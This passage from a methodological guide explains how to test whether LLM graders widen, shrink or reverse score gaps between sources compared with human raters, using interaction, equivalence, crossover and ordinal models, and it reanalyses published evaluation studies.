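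A high score on an agreement measure may also lead researchers to choose the wrong grader. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) used five commercial LLMs to rate whether texts were toxic. The grader selected by the usual validation methods did 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings of the same text. The cause was ambiguity in the ratings, not differences between sources. But the team also checked graders directly on the figure an evaluator wants, such as the share of toxic texts. The equivalent check here is to compare the gap between sources in the LLM's ratings with the gap in the human ratings.

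### Plotting the differences by source

Bland and Altman proposed a plot that shows disagreement more clearly than a correlation does. For each item, the researcher plots the difference between the two measurements against their mean. One horizontal line marks the average difference, and two more mark the limits of agreement, which are two standard deviations above and below that average. About 95% of the differences should fall between these limits if they follow a bell curve.

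For the two breathing devices, the average difference was only −2.1 litres per minute and the correlation was 0.94. But the limits of agreement ran from −79.7 to 75.5 litres per minute, which the authors considered unacceptable for clinical use. They advise deciding in advance how large a difference would matter.

A plot that doesn't separate the sources can still hide a reversal. For the grader that reverses the 0.6-point gap, the average difference from people is 0 and the limits are about ±2.2, which looks like ordinary noise around a fair grader. If the researcher gives each source its own colour and average line, the artists' works centre on −0.6 and the AI system's on +0.6. The lines are 1.2 points apart, which is the grader's error in the source gap. The two are always equal, because subtracting one source's average difference from the other's gives the same result as subtracting the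 gap in human ratings from the gap in the grader's.

The split plot can also help to distinguish bias towards a source from a compressed scale. A grader that avoids extreme scores will rate good works too low and bad works too high, whatever their source. The points then slope downwards, and the sources differ mainly because their works lie at different places along the same slope. If one source's works lie higher than another's at the same mean score, compression alone is a poor explanation.

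In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and an LLM grader scored a sample of work that participants had produced with GPT or Claude models. On average, the grader scored the GPT work 0.33 points higher than people did and the Claude work 0.15 points higher. Using its scores instead of people's would have shifted a comparison of the two by 0.18 points in GPT's favour. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .07), but that doesn't show that the grader treated both families equally.

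Splitting scores by source is useful even when the human and grader averages for each source are very highly correlated. *FindLink* (2026), a study of how well AI systems assess possible connections between scientific findings, reports a correlation of 0.958 between the average scores that people and an LLM grader gave to 12 systems. The two averages for a system typically differed by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 5. But Hunyuan-7B received 3.48 from people and 2.25 from the grader, so any comparison involving this system could have been wrong by more than a point.

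### How little a match over a few sources proves

Many studies compare only three to five sources, so a grader can match the human order by luck. Four sources can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so a grader that ranked them at random would match the human order about 4% of the time. With three sources, it would match one time in six. A two-sided test also counts a complete reversal as an extreme result, so with four sources its p-value cannot fall below 2/24, or .083, and even a perfect match is not statistically significant at the usual .05 level.

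*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for five models' interpretations of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. The two rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of .60 (p = .28). People ranked GPT-5.1 first, but Claude ranked it third, behind Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout.

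With only five models, a correlation of .60 is weak evidence that a grader ranks them as humans do. A random ranking would match the human order at least that well 17.5% of the time (21 of 120 possible orders). An exact two-sided test gives p = .35, slightly higher than the published approximate p-value.

The authors conclude that LLM graders are better suited to eliminating weak models than to choosing the best one, since people and the grader agreed on the bottom two. This advice is reasonable, but the study gives it little support. A random ranking would have a one in ten chance of picking the same bottom two. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often produced sentences that broke off in the middle, which is an unusually easy fault to notice. The human ranking is also uncertain, because people rated only 12 interpretations from each model.

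These problems do not show that the grader ranked the models badly, because five sources are too few to tell. More works from the same five would make their means more precise but would not add sources to rank. A larger set of sources makes a chance match much less likely. The six models in *EuroExec* can be ranked in 720 ways, so the perfect match there is unlikely to be luck, but the grader still exaggerated the distances between them.

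### A small average difference in language tests

Averages across whole studies can hide disagreement in the same way. *Differences between human and AI scoring* (Li, Xiao and Mao, 2026) combined 21 studies of English speaking and writing tests in which people and automated systems scored the same learners. It expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the AI mean minus the human mean, divided by the standard deviation.

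AI scores were slightly lower than human scores on average, but the difference was not significant (−0.14 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to 0.18, p = .38). However, the results varied widely between studies. I², the share of that variation that sampling error cannot explain, was 99.95%. I² can approach 100% just because studies are large, and one of these had more than 350,000 participants. Tau², the estimated variance of the true differences, is a better measure of how much the results varied, and it was 0.54. If the true differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −1.6 and +1.3 standard deviations. The average was therefore near zero even though some systems were much stricter than people and others were much more lenient.

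Some of this variation is related to the age and type of the system. In the three studies from 2007 to 2015, AI scores were on average 0.63 standard deviations higher than human scores. In the 13 studies from 2021 to 2025, they were 0.38 lower, although that difference was not significant. In the five studies of LLMs, AI scores averaged 1.14 standard deviations below human scores, while the averages for other types of system were 0.11 to 0.18 above. Li and colleagues suggest that the older systems came closer to human scores because their developers built them for marking.

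The figure for LLMs should be treated with caution. Two of the five studies have the same means, standard deviations and number of participants in the summary table, so the analysis may have counted the same data twice. Two other pairs of studies also share their means and standard deviations. One of the checks also contains an error. Without the small studies, the reported difference is −0.09, with a standard error of 0.14 and a p-value of .038, but that difference and standard error imply a p-value of about .54.

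These errors could change the exact averages, but they are unlikely to explain such large differences between studies. Li and colleagues also note that graders can disagree widely about individual learners even when d is small. Because language learners produced all the work, the analysis covers only level, not source gaps.

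## How does a test for a rater-by-source interaction work?

A rater-by-source interaction is the difference between two source gaps. If people rate artists 2 points above an AI system and a grader rates them only 0.6 points above it, the interaction is 1.4 points. For two sources, A and B, and two rater types, the formula is

interaction = (people's mean for A − people's mean for B) − (grader's mean for A − grader's mean for B)

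The formula needs all four means because the difference between people's and the grader's scores for one source depends partly on how strict the grader is, and one rater type's gap between two sources depends partly on how good the works are. Subtracting one rater type's gap between the sources from the other's removes any constant difference in strictness and any difference in quality that both rater types see equally.

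### From four means to a two-sample test

If people and the grader scored the same works, the researcher can get the same number from the differences for individual works, as in the Bland–Altman plot split by source. Here are eight invented works, with the average human score for each:

| Work | Source | People | Grader | People − grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artist | 5.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Artist | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
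| 3 | Artist | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Artist | 5.0 | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| 5 | AI system | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 6 | AI system | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| 7 | AI system | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| 8 | AI system | 3.0 | 4.4 | −1.4 |

The gap between the artists and the AI system is 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 in people's ratings and 4.7 − 4.1 = 0.6 in the grader's, so the interaction is 1.4. The differences in the last column average +0.3 for the artists and −1.1 for the AI system, which are also 1.4 apart. The interaction can therefore be tested with an ordinary two-sample comparison, such as a t-test, between the artists' four differences and the AI system's four. The variance of the differences is 0.06 for the artists and 0.04 for the AI system, so the standard error is √(0.06/4 + 0.04/4), or 0.16, and the interaction is almost nine standard errors from zero.

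Using the differences makes the test more precise because people and the grader both tend to give better works higher scores, so much of the variation between works cancels out. Treating the four sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.44 here. The gain in precision shrinks when the two rater types hardly agree about individual works.

### Why two separate p-values do not test the interaction

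Testing each rater type's gap separately and finding only one significant does not show that the gaps differ, although this is a common shortcut. Gelman and Stern (2006) point out in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant* that a change in significance is often not itself significant. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example of two identical experiments with p = .2 and p = .005, whose results lie 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. The results differ by 1.53, but that difference has a standard error of √2, or 1.41, so chance alone could easily produce it.

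The shortcut is common. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found that 78 tested the difference between two effects correctly and 79 used the shortcut.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, by Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, reports enough data to show what the shortcut misses. The researchers took 100 stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, and had five LLMs write 20 stories each. Then 115 people gave 441 evaluations, about 2.2 per story, and Llama 3.3 70B scored every story. Both the people and the model rated 11 dimensions on a scale from 1 to 5, without being told who had written the stories.

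The published p-values test the gap between the AI and human-written stories within each rater type. They don't test whether that gap differs between people and the grader, so the table below adds this comparison. Each gap is the AI mean minus the human-written mean. A negative interaction means that the grader favoured the AI stories more than people did.

| Dimension | People's gap (p) | Grader's gap (p) | Interaction | Interaction ÷ standard error |
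|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.23 (.025) | 0.55 (<.001) | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Effectiveness | 0.16 (.239) | 0.39 (<.001) | −0.23 | −1.7 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 (.005) | 0.14 (<.001) | +0.23 | +1.7 |
| Fluency | 0.19 (.191) | 0.57 (<.001) | −0.38 | −2.6 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 (.130) | 0.64 (<.001) | −0.45 | −3.1 |
| Novelty | 0.15 (.293) | 0.70 (<.001) | −0.55 | −3.2 |
| Originality | 0.05 (.845) | 0.32 (<.001) | −0.27 | −1.9 |
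| Surprise | −0.13 (.271) | 0.13 (.013) | −0.26 | −1.7 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 (.542) | 0.54 (.004) | −0.45 | −1.7 |
| Value | 0.18 (.203) | 0.35 (<.001) | −0.17 | −1.1 |
| Creativity | 0.11 (.569) | 0.10 (.004) | +0.01 | +0.1 |

For Creativity, people's gap is 0.11 and the grader's is 0.10, but only the grader's is significant, because its scores hardly varied. It gave every AI story a 5 and the human-written ones an average of 4.90, so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for a larger gap. For Novelty, the grader's gap is more than four times people's. For Elaboration, the grader favoured the AI stories less than people did. For Authenticity, the shortcut fails in the opposite way, since both gaps are significant but the interaction is still more than two standard errors from zero.

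The shortcut would find a disagreement on nine dimensions, all except Authenticity and Elaboration. The interaction is more than two standard errors from zero on only four. With 11 tests, one such result can easily arise by chance. A standard correction for this raises the threshold to about 2.8 standard errors, which only Flexibility and Novelty exceed. Tutone and colleagues are still right that the grader leaned further towards the AI stories overall, since its average gap across the 11 dimensions was 0.40 and people's was 0.14. But people leaned the same way on every dimension except Surprise.

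The standard errors here are calculated from the four published ones (for Creativity, √(0.09² + 0.09² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.13). They don't account for both rater types having scored the same stories, so they are probably somewhat too large. The correction would be small because the two rater types rarely agreed about individual stories. The rank correlation between their scores for the human-written stories was highest for Elaboration, at 0.31. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, allowing for this correlation would reduce the standard error for Elaboration from 0.133 to about 0.120 and bring the interaction to 1.9 standard errors. A researcher with the scores for each story could calculate the standard errors directly.

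Translation could also account for some of the interaction if the grader read the human-written stories in the original English. Every story was available in English and Italian, and 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so anyone who read those in Italian rated wording that came from an AI.

### A model for more sources and more raters

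Most studies have more than two sources, several human raters and repeated runs of the grader. A mixed-effects model, which is a regression that also models the variation among individual works and raters, handles these in one equation:

score = μ + α(source) + β(rater type) + γ(source, rater type) + u(work) + v(rater) + d(work, rater type) + error

The meaning of the first four terms depends on the baseline. Here it is people's ratings of artists.

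| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | People's mean score for artists |
| α | How far people's mean for another source lies from their mean for artists |
| β | How much higher or lower the grader scores artists than people do |
| γ | The interaction: how far the grader's gap between a source and the artists departs from people's |
| u | How much better or worse a work is than the average for its source, according to all raters |
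| v | How lenient or strict an individual rater is |
| d | How much more one rater type likes a particular work than the other does |
| error | Whatever remains, such as the variation between two runs of the same grader |

The model estimates α, β and γ as fixed numbers. It treats u, v and d as random draws from bell curves and estimates the curves' widths. Without d, the model would count thirty runs of a grader on one drawing as thirty separate pieces of evidence about how that grader treats the source.

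In the invented example with three graders, grader A scored everything a point higher than people did, so β = +1 and γ = 0 for both amateurs and the AI system. Grader B compressed the gaps between sources, so β = −0.8, with γ = +0.8 for amateurs and +1.6 for the AI system. Grader C reversed the order of the sources, so β = −2, with γ = +2 for amateurs and +4 for the AI system.

To test for the interaction, the researcher fits the model with and without γ and compares the two log-likelihoods, which measure how well each version fits the data. If there is no interaction, twice the difference between them approximately follows a χ² distribution, with degrees of freedom counted as in the drawing study. If the test covers several graders at once, as it did in that study, the researcher then has to examine each grader's γ values to see which graders differ from the human raters.

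Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) build similar models in steps in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. They start with a term for the grader, add one for the AI system that wrote the answer, and then add one for each combination of the two. In one version, each grader's severity comes from a distribution for its type, human or automated, so the model can estimate the difference between the types and still show that one person is unusually harsh. They also treat scores from 1 to 10 as ordered categories. The model places each answer on a continuous hidden scale, and estimated cutpoints divide that scale into the ten scores.

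Researchers need to check how their software codes the categories before they interpret an interaction coefficient. If human raters and artists are coded 0, and the LLM grader and the AI system are coded 1, the interaction coefficient is the difference between the gaps. Dubois and colleagues code two categories as −1 and +1, which makes the grader coefficient half the difference between the graders. If both variables are coded that way, the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the difference between the gaps.

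The model also shows whether graders disagree because some are stricter than others or for another reason. In a simulated example, Dubois and colleagues found that agreement between graders was below zero on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose substantially when they removed each grader's average severity from the predicted scores, because the graders had mostly differed in how strict they were.

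*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, found a similar pattern with actual LLM graders. Five of them rescored answers that another LLM had graded. Their strictness changed how many answers reached the 50-point pass mark, but the order of the systems remained stable. Correcting each grader's scores by their average difference from the scores of a panel of human reviewers largely restored the pass rates. A single constant per grader can do this only if the grader is about equally strict with every system, at least near the pass mark.

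### Separating spread from order

Graders B and C both have positive γ values, and with enough works both would produce a significant interaction. But grader B only compresses the gaps, while grader C reverses them. A regression of the grader's source means on people's source means can tell them apart. With h for people's mean for a source, g for the grader's, and a bar for the average across sources, the slope is

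b = Σ(h − h̄)(g − ḡ) / Σ(h − h̄)²

A slope of 1 means the grader spreads the sources as widely as people do. With a slope between 0 and 1, the grader compresses the gaps; above 1, it exaggerates them; and below 0, it tends to reverse the order. Graders A, B and C have slopes of 1, 0.2 and −1. Arnal and colleagues compared six AI models on business questions. The grader's grand mean and order both matched the experts', but the slope is 1.66.

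With only two sources, the slope is the grader's gap between them divided by the human raters' gap. For the stories, the slope is 0.38 for Elaboration and 4.7 for Novelty. It becomes unreliable when the human raters' gap is close to zero. For Originality, the grader's gap is 0.32 and the human raters' gap is 0.05, which gives a slope of 6.4. If the human raters' true gap were 0.10, which is well within the uncertainty, the slope would be 3.2.

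A grader can have a slope of 1 and still rank the sources in a different order from people. Suppose people's means for three sources are 5, 4 and 3, and the grader's are 5, 2.5 and 3. The slope is exactly 1 because, when people's means are equally spaced, it depends only on the two outer sources. But the grader rates the middle source lowest. The researcher therefore also has to check how far each source lies from the regression line.

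These distances and the slope together account for the whole interaction between people and one grader. To measure the interaction, we take the difference between the two rater types for each source, subtract the average difference, square the results and add them up. The total equals (b − 1)² × Σ(h − h̄)² plus the sum of the squared distances from the line. For the business questions, the total is 0.381, and the slope accounts for 0.333 of it, or 87%, so that grader disagreed with the experts mostly by exaggerating the gaps between sources. In the example with a slope of 1 and a misplaced middle source, the slope accounts for none of the interaction.

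Noise in the human ratings pushes the slope towards zero, which can make an accurate grader seem to compress the gaps between sources. If the true source means have a standard deviation of 0.3 and rater noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.15 to each, a grader with a true slope of 1 will show an average slope of roughly 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0225), or 0.8. Researchers can estimate this noise by comparing random halves of the human raters.

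### Testing whether the order has really reversed

A negative slope can also arise by chance. Medical statisticians face an equivalent problem when they test whether a treatment helps one group of patients and harms another, which they call a crossover or qualitative interaction. If the treatment helps both groups but by different amounts, the interaction is non-crossover, or quantitative. Gail and Simon published a test for crossover interactions in 1985. To apply it to graders, we can treat each rater type as a group of patients and its source gap as the treatment effect.

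The null hypothesis is that all the true gaps point the same way. The researcher divides each gap by its standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares separately for positive and negative gaps. The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums, which is large only if there is strong evidence of gaps in both directions. The calculation needs only the gaps and their standard errors, so readers can often apply it to published tables.

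With two rater types, the test amounts to requiring each gap to be significant in its own direction on a one-sided test. In the story study, the gaps had opposite signs only for surprise. People's gap was −0.13, or 1.0 standard errors below zero, and the grader's was +0.13, or 1.7 standard errors above. The smaller of these distances, squared, is 1.04, which gives p = .15, so the data don't establish that the grader reversed people's preference.

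*Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) describes a medical trial in which a significant interaction was similarly weak evidence of a reversal. Surgeons cooled some patients during operations on ruptured brain aneurysms. Among men, 69% of cooled patients recovered well, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The ordinary interaction test gave p = .03, but two crossover tests gave p-values above .2, because the two-point difference among women could easily have been chance.

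The other test was Piantadosi and Gail's range test, which uses only the largest and smallest effects. With two groups, it is equivalent to Gail and Simon's test. Piantadosi and Gail say it is better at finding one or two exceptions among many groups, so it might suit a study in which one LLM grader out of ten ranks the sources in the opposite order from the others. Gail and Simon's test should do better when several groups show effects in each direction. Bayman and colleagues report that statisticians recommend running either test only after the ordinary interaction test is significant.

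In medicine, non-crossover interactions usually matter less because the same treatment is best for everyone. With LLM graders, they matter whenever a study reports the size of the source gap.

Reversals that meet the crossover criterion do occur. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of AI systems for which human voters significantly preferred one system. GPT-6 Luna had a significant preference on 14 of those pairs, and on seven it preferred the system that voters had not. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had significant preferences on all 23 and differed from the voters on only one. These counts have no correction for testing 23 pairs, but seven such reversals are unlikely to be due to chance.

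The same study shows why it helps to look at specific sources as well as the overall ranking. For every judge, random errors at the rate it disagreed with the voters could have produced a rank correlation as low as the one observed. With nine systems, the correlation could not distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Han and Kim did find systematic differences when they grouped the systems by provider and compared how often each judge and the voters favoured each group. Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured Anthropic's systems.

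### Decisiveness and bias across many sources

With dozens of sources, a researcher can estimate a grader's spread separately from its bias towards particular sources. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) did this for 63 AI systems that had answered the same 500 instructions. They used 48 graders: eight reward models (models trained to output a quality score) and ten LLMs, each given four kinds of prompt. They turned the scores into win rates for every pair of systems and compared these with win rates from human votes in Chatbot Arena.

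Their measure of spread is decisiveness. Win rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line fits them poorly. The team instead related the grader's win rates to people's with a curve from the beta distribution that has a single parameter, α. At α = 1, the grader's win rates match people's. Above 1, the grader exaggerates the difference between strong and weak systems, and below 1 it understates it. At α = 2, the curve is 3x² − 2x³, so a system that wins 70% of human votes against another would win 78% according to the grader. LLMs were usually more decisive when the prompt asked for a quality score, especially a verbal one from "Very Bad" to "Very Good".

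A grader's bias towards a system is the win rate the grader gives it minus the win rate people give it, averaged over all its opponents. A decisive grader will automatically appear biased towards strong systems and against weak ones. To remove this effect, Gera and colleagues replaced people's win rates with the values the fitted curve predicts for that grader. The remaining bias corresponds to the distances from the regression line in the simpler method. Most graders favoured Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They were biased against an older version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the graders.

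The standard deviation of a grader's corrected biases, δ, measures how unevenly it treats the systems. Graders with a higher δ ranked the systems less accurately (r = −0.56), and more decisive graders ranked them more accurately (r = 0.55). The two traits were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.07). Decisiveness itself cannot improve a ranking, because the curve never moves a win rate across 50%. More likely, random errors pull a grader's win rates towards 50% and also make its ranking less accurate.

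In this comparison, people voted on different prompts and answers from those the graders scored, so some of the apparent bias may reflect differences in the material. A test in which both rate the same works would avoid this problem. Gera and colleagues add that the votes came from many people with different preferences, which may have made the human win rates less extreme and the graders seem more decisive.

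### How to show that the gaps are close enough

A non-significant interaction can mean that the gaps match, or that the study was too small or noisy to detect a difference. To provide evidence that they match, the researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference between the gaps that would be harmless for the study's purpose. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, which *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) traces to a 1987 article by Schuirmann. One test must reject the hypothesis that the interaction is at or below the negative margin, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it is at or above the positive margin. At the 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the interaction lies wholly within the margins.

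*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of LLM graders' biases, used this procedure to check that 250 pairs of texts were equal in quality. The ratings showed no significant difference between the texts in a pair. Because that does not prove equality, the researchers also ran an equivalence test with a preset margin of 0.30 points on a 5-point scale.

An equivalence test can succeed even when the data show some sign of a difference. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of two AI systems that adjust sound, using an equivalence margin of 0.25 points on a 5-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. Because the interval lay within the margin, the researchers concluded that the systems were equivalent for practical purposes, even though it excluded zero.

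A test for source gaps has to cover both directions, because a grader that exaggerates a gap misleads as much as one that shrinks it. Similarly, *AltRA-Test* (2026) has two versions of its test for agreement between annotators. The standard version checks only that replacing a person with an LLM doesn't lower agreement by more than a margin. The second version also fails an LLM that raises agreement too much, because labels more consistent than people's don't reflect how people judge.

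The choice of margin largely determines what an equivalence result means. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins from the data and warns that they are therefore only bounds, which rule out effects above a certain size but don't establish equivalence. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of how much human annotators differ from one another. This suits a test of whether an LLM could pass as another annotator, but it suits a comparison of sources less well, because the margin may be larger than the source gap if people disagree widely.

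For Creativity in the story study, the interaction was 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.13, so its 90% interval runs from about −0.21 to +0.23. With a margin of 0.25, the grader would pass. But people's gap was only 0.11, so a grader that ranked the sources in the opposite order, with a gap of −0.10, would also be within 0.25 of it. The margin has to be smaller than the human gap to rule out a reversed ranking. A margin of half the human gap would also keep the grader's gap between half and one and a half times people's. Since the human gap is unknown beforehand, the researcher can base the margin on an earlier study or on the smallest gap worth reporting.

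In *AgentEval*, Vu and colleagues (2025) treated a non-significant result as evidence that LLM and human raters agreed. Ten people rated 30 short news articles from 1 to 5 on five qualities. GPT-4 had written 15 of the articles, and a model the paper calls Ollama 3.1 had written the rest. Ten LLM "agents", each given the age, job and personality traits of one participant, then rated the same articles. The null hypothesis was "Agent is aligned with Human in judgement simulation". Vu and colleagues accepted it for coherence (p = .134), relevance (.283), interestingness (.343) and clarity (.921), and rejected it for fairness (p < .00001).

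With that null hypothesis, a smaller or noisier study would have found more alignment. The published sums of squares allow an equivalence test instead, at least on the overall level, again assuming that all 600 ratings are independent. For interestingness, the agents' average differed from people's by 0.11 points, with a 90% interval of −0.08 to 0.30. This difference is not significant, but the interval extends beyond a margin of 0.25, so it doesn't establish equivalence either. For the average over all five qualities, the difference of 0.15 is highly significant (p = .000007), but its interval, 0.10 to 0.21, lies within the margin. Coherence, relevance and clarity would also pass the equivalence test, so the agents may well have matched people's level on those qualities.

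None of these tests compares GPT-4's articles with the other model's, because the analysis pooled them. Vu and colleagues report that people and agents both found GPT-4's articles fairer but less interesting, and conclude that the ratings align closely whichever model wrote the article, but they didn't test the interaction between rater and model. Agreement about individual articles was weak, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.38.

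The team could have run the test simply by subtracting the agents' average rating of each article from people's, then comparing the 15 differences for GPT-4 with the 15 for the other model. Based on the published errors, the differences for coherence had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the 90% interval for the interaction would have extended about 0.10 to either side of the estimate. That is narrow enough to show equivalence within 0.25 points if the gap between the two models was similar in people's and agents' ratings. For interestingness, the standard deviation was about 0.58 and the interval would have extended about 0.36 to either side, so even identical gaps in the sample would not have shown equivalence within 0.25 points.

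## When does the rating scale itself create or hide a difference?

The interaction test subtracts one gap in points from another, so it treats a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale. This assumption fails most clearly at the top, where a grader that has given a good work 7 out of 7 can't give a better one a higher score. This ceiling effect hides differences between the best works.

Suppose people and an LLM grader agree about the relative quality of eight works, four by artists and four by an AI system. The grader is more lenient, but it has to record anything above 7 as 7:

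| Grader's extra leniency | Artists' scores | AI system's scores | Source gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as people) | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 points | 6, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 0.75 |
| 3 points | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7, 7 | 0.25 |

A grader that differs from people only in being 3 points more lenient produces an interaction of 0.75 points. The result can also look more precise than it is, because the ceiling removes variation within each source and shrinks the standard error. This happened when Llama 3.3 gave AI stories perfect scores for creativity. A floor has the same effects on a strict grader's scores.

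A ceiling can also hide a real disagreement. If the grader adds 3 points to the artists' works but only 2 to the AI system's, its underlying gap is 2 points, twice the gap in people's ratings. But because the scale stops at 7, the grader records means of 7 and 6. The gap in its scores is then 1 point, the same as in people's, and the test finds no interaction.

A simple precaution is to report the share of scores at the top and bottom of the scale for each rater type and source. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of viewers' ratings of captions from different sources, found that up to 37% of the ratings of understanding were at the top of the scale. The researchers therefore reran their main analyses with the kind of model for ordered categories described below.

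### Interactions that disappear when the scale is stretched

Ceilings are one case of a more general problem, which is that equal differences in a measured score may reflect unequal differences in what researchers want to know about. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that memory researchers measure the probability of a correct answer to learn about something unobserved, such as the quality of a memory. Usually they can assume only that one rises with the other, not that the two rise in proportion.

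Ratings have the same problem. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 7, people give artists a mean rating of 5 and an AI system 3, while a grader gives them 6.33 and 5. The gap is 2 points for people and 1.33 for the grader. We can also divide each mean's distance from the bottom of the scale by its distance from the top. For people, this ratio is 4/2 = 2 for artists and 2/4 = 0.5 for the AI system. For the grader, the ratios are 8 and 2. The artists' ratio is four times the AI system's in both cases, so the gaps are equal on a logarithmic scale of these ratios and the interaction disappears.

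*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction removable if rescaling the ratings without changing their order can eliminate it. A removable interaction is weak evidence that the grader is less sensitive than people to the difference between sources. Replacing people with this grader would still shrink a published gap from 2 points to 1.33.

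Such stretching cannot remove a crossover, which Loftus defines as occurring in either of two ways. The rater types may rank the sources differently, as people and grader C do in the invented example. Or the order of the rater types' scores may differ between sources, as with grader B, which scores artists lower than people do and the AI system higher. This is not a reversal under Gail and Simon's test, because grader B ranks the sources as people do. But both of grader B's means lie between people's two means, so its gap stays smaller than theirs however we stretch a scale that they share. In *EuroExec*, by contrast, the grader of business answers has means for the best and worst models that lie outside the experts' means, so it exaggerates that gap on any shared scale.

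Researchers often overlook the distinction between removable and nonremovable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of a psychology journal and classified only four as nonremovable. They also warn against relying on a condition where scores are near the ceiling and show no difference, because tests there have little power. A zero gap between near-perfect scores therefore doesn't show that a grader finds two sources equally good.

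### Treating scores as ordered categories

The argument about crossovers applies when the scale stretches the averages. If it distorts individual scores before they are averaged, even the order of two means can be wrong. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) showed this for ordinal scores, whose order is meaningful but whose distances may not be. Treating the distances as meaningful produced false differences, missed real ones and sometimes reversed the order of the means. The same errors affected interactions, and averaging several rating scales did not solve the problem.

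They recommend an ordered-probit model, which uses a hidden scale and cutpoints as Dubois and colleagues' model does. If the hidden values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(score ≤ k) = Φ((c_k − μ) / σ)

where c_k is the cutpoint between scores k and k + 1, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The researcher compares the sources by μ and not by their average scores.

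The model can correct for a ceiling effect. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5 with cutpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 and σ set to 1, people's hidden means might be 4 for artists and 3 for the AI system. If the grader's hidden means are 5.5 and 4.5, it is more lenient than people, but the gap between the two sources is the same.

| | People | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, artists | 3.93 | 4.82 |
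| Average score, AI system | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| Gap in average scores | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Share of 5s, artists | 31% | 84% |
| Share of 5s, AI system | 7% | 50% |
| Gap on the hidden scale | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap between the two hidden means is the same for the grader and for people, so the 0.43-point interaction in the average scores is spurious. The shares of 5s are enough to correct it. The grader's shares are 84% and 50%. On a standard bell curve, 84% of values lie above −1 and 50% lie above 0, so the grader's hidden means are one unit apart. People's shares are 31% and 7%, which are the shares of values above 0.5 and 1.5, so their hidden means are also one unit apart.

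Differences in σ can put the sources' average scores in the opposite order from their hidden means. Suppose artists' works have a hidden mean of 5 and vary widely (σ = 2), while an AI system's works have a hidden mean of 4.6 and vary little (σ = 0.5). With the same cutpoints, the average scores are 4.2 for the artists and 4.6 for the AI system. The artists' best works can't score above the top of the scale, but their worst ones still lower the average. To avoid this error, the ordinal model has to estimate a separate σ for each source, which many programs don't do by default.

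Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give a tutorial for fitting ordinal regression models in the statistics language R. If a grader gives every work from a source the top score, these models can show that the source's hidden mean is high, but not how high.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testers use a related model for exams with several raters, the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It describes the choice between two neighbouring scores:

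log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ(work) − δ(criterion) − α(rater) − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives a work the score k on one criterion, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the score just below. θ is the quality of the work, and α is the severity of the rater. δ is the difficulty of the criterion; for instance, high scores may be harder to get for originality than for vividness. The threshold τ(k) is how hard it is for any work to move up from k − 1 to k.

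All four terms are in logits, the units of log-odds. If θ is 1 and the other terms are 0, the odds of the higher score are e¹, or 2.7 to 1, so the rater picks it 73% of the time when giving one of the two scores. If the rater's severity is also 1, the odds fall to 1 to 1. Because severity acts on the log-odds and not on the points, the model predicts that a lenient rater's scores will bunch up near the top, and this bunching is not counted as an interaction.

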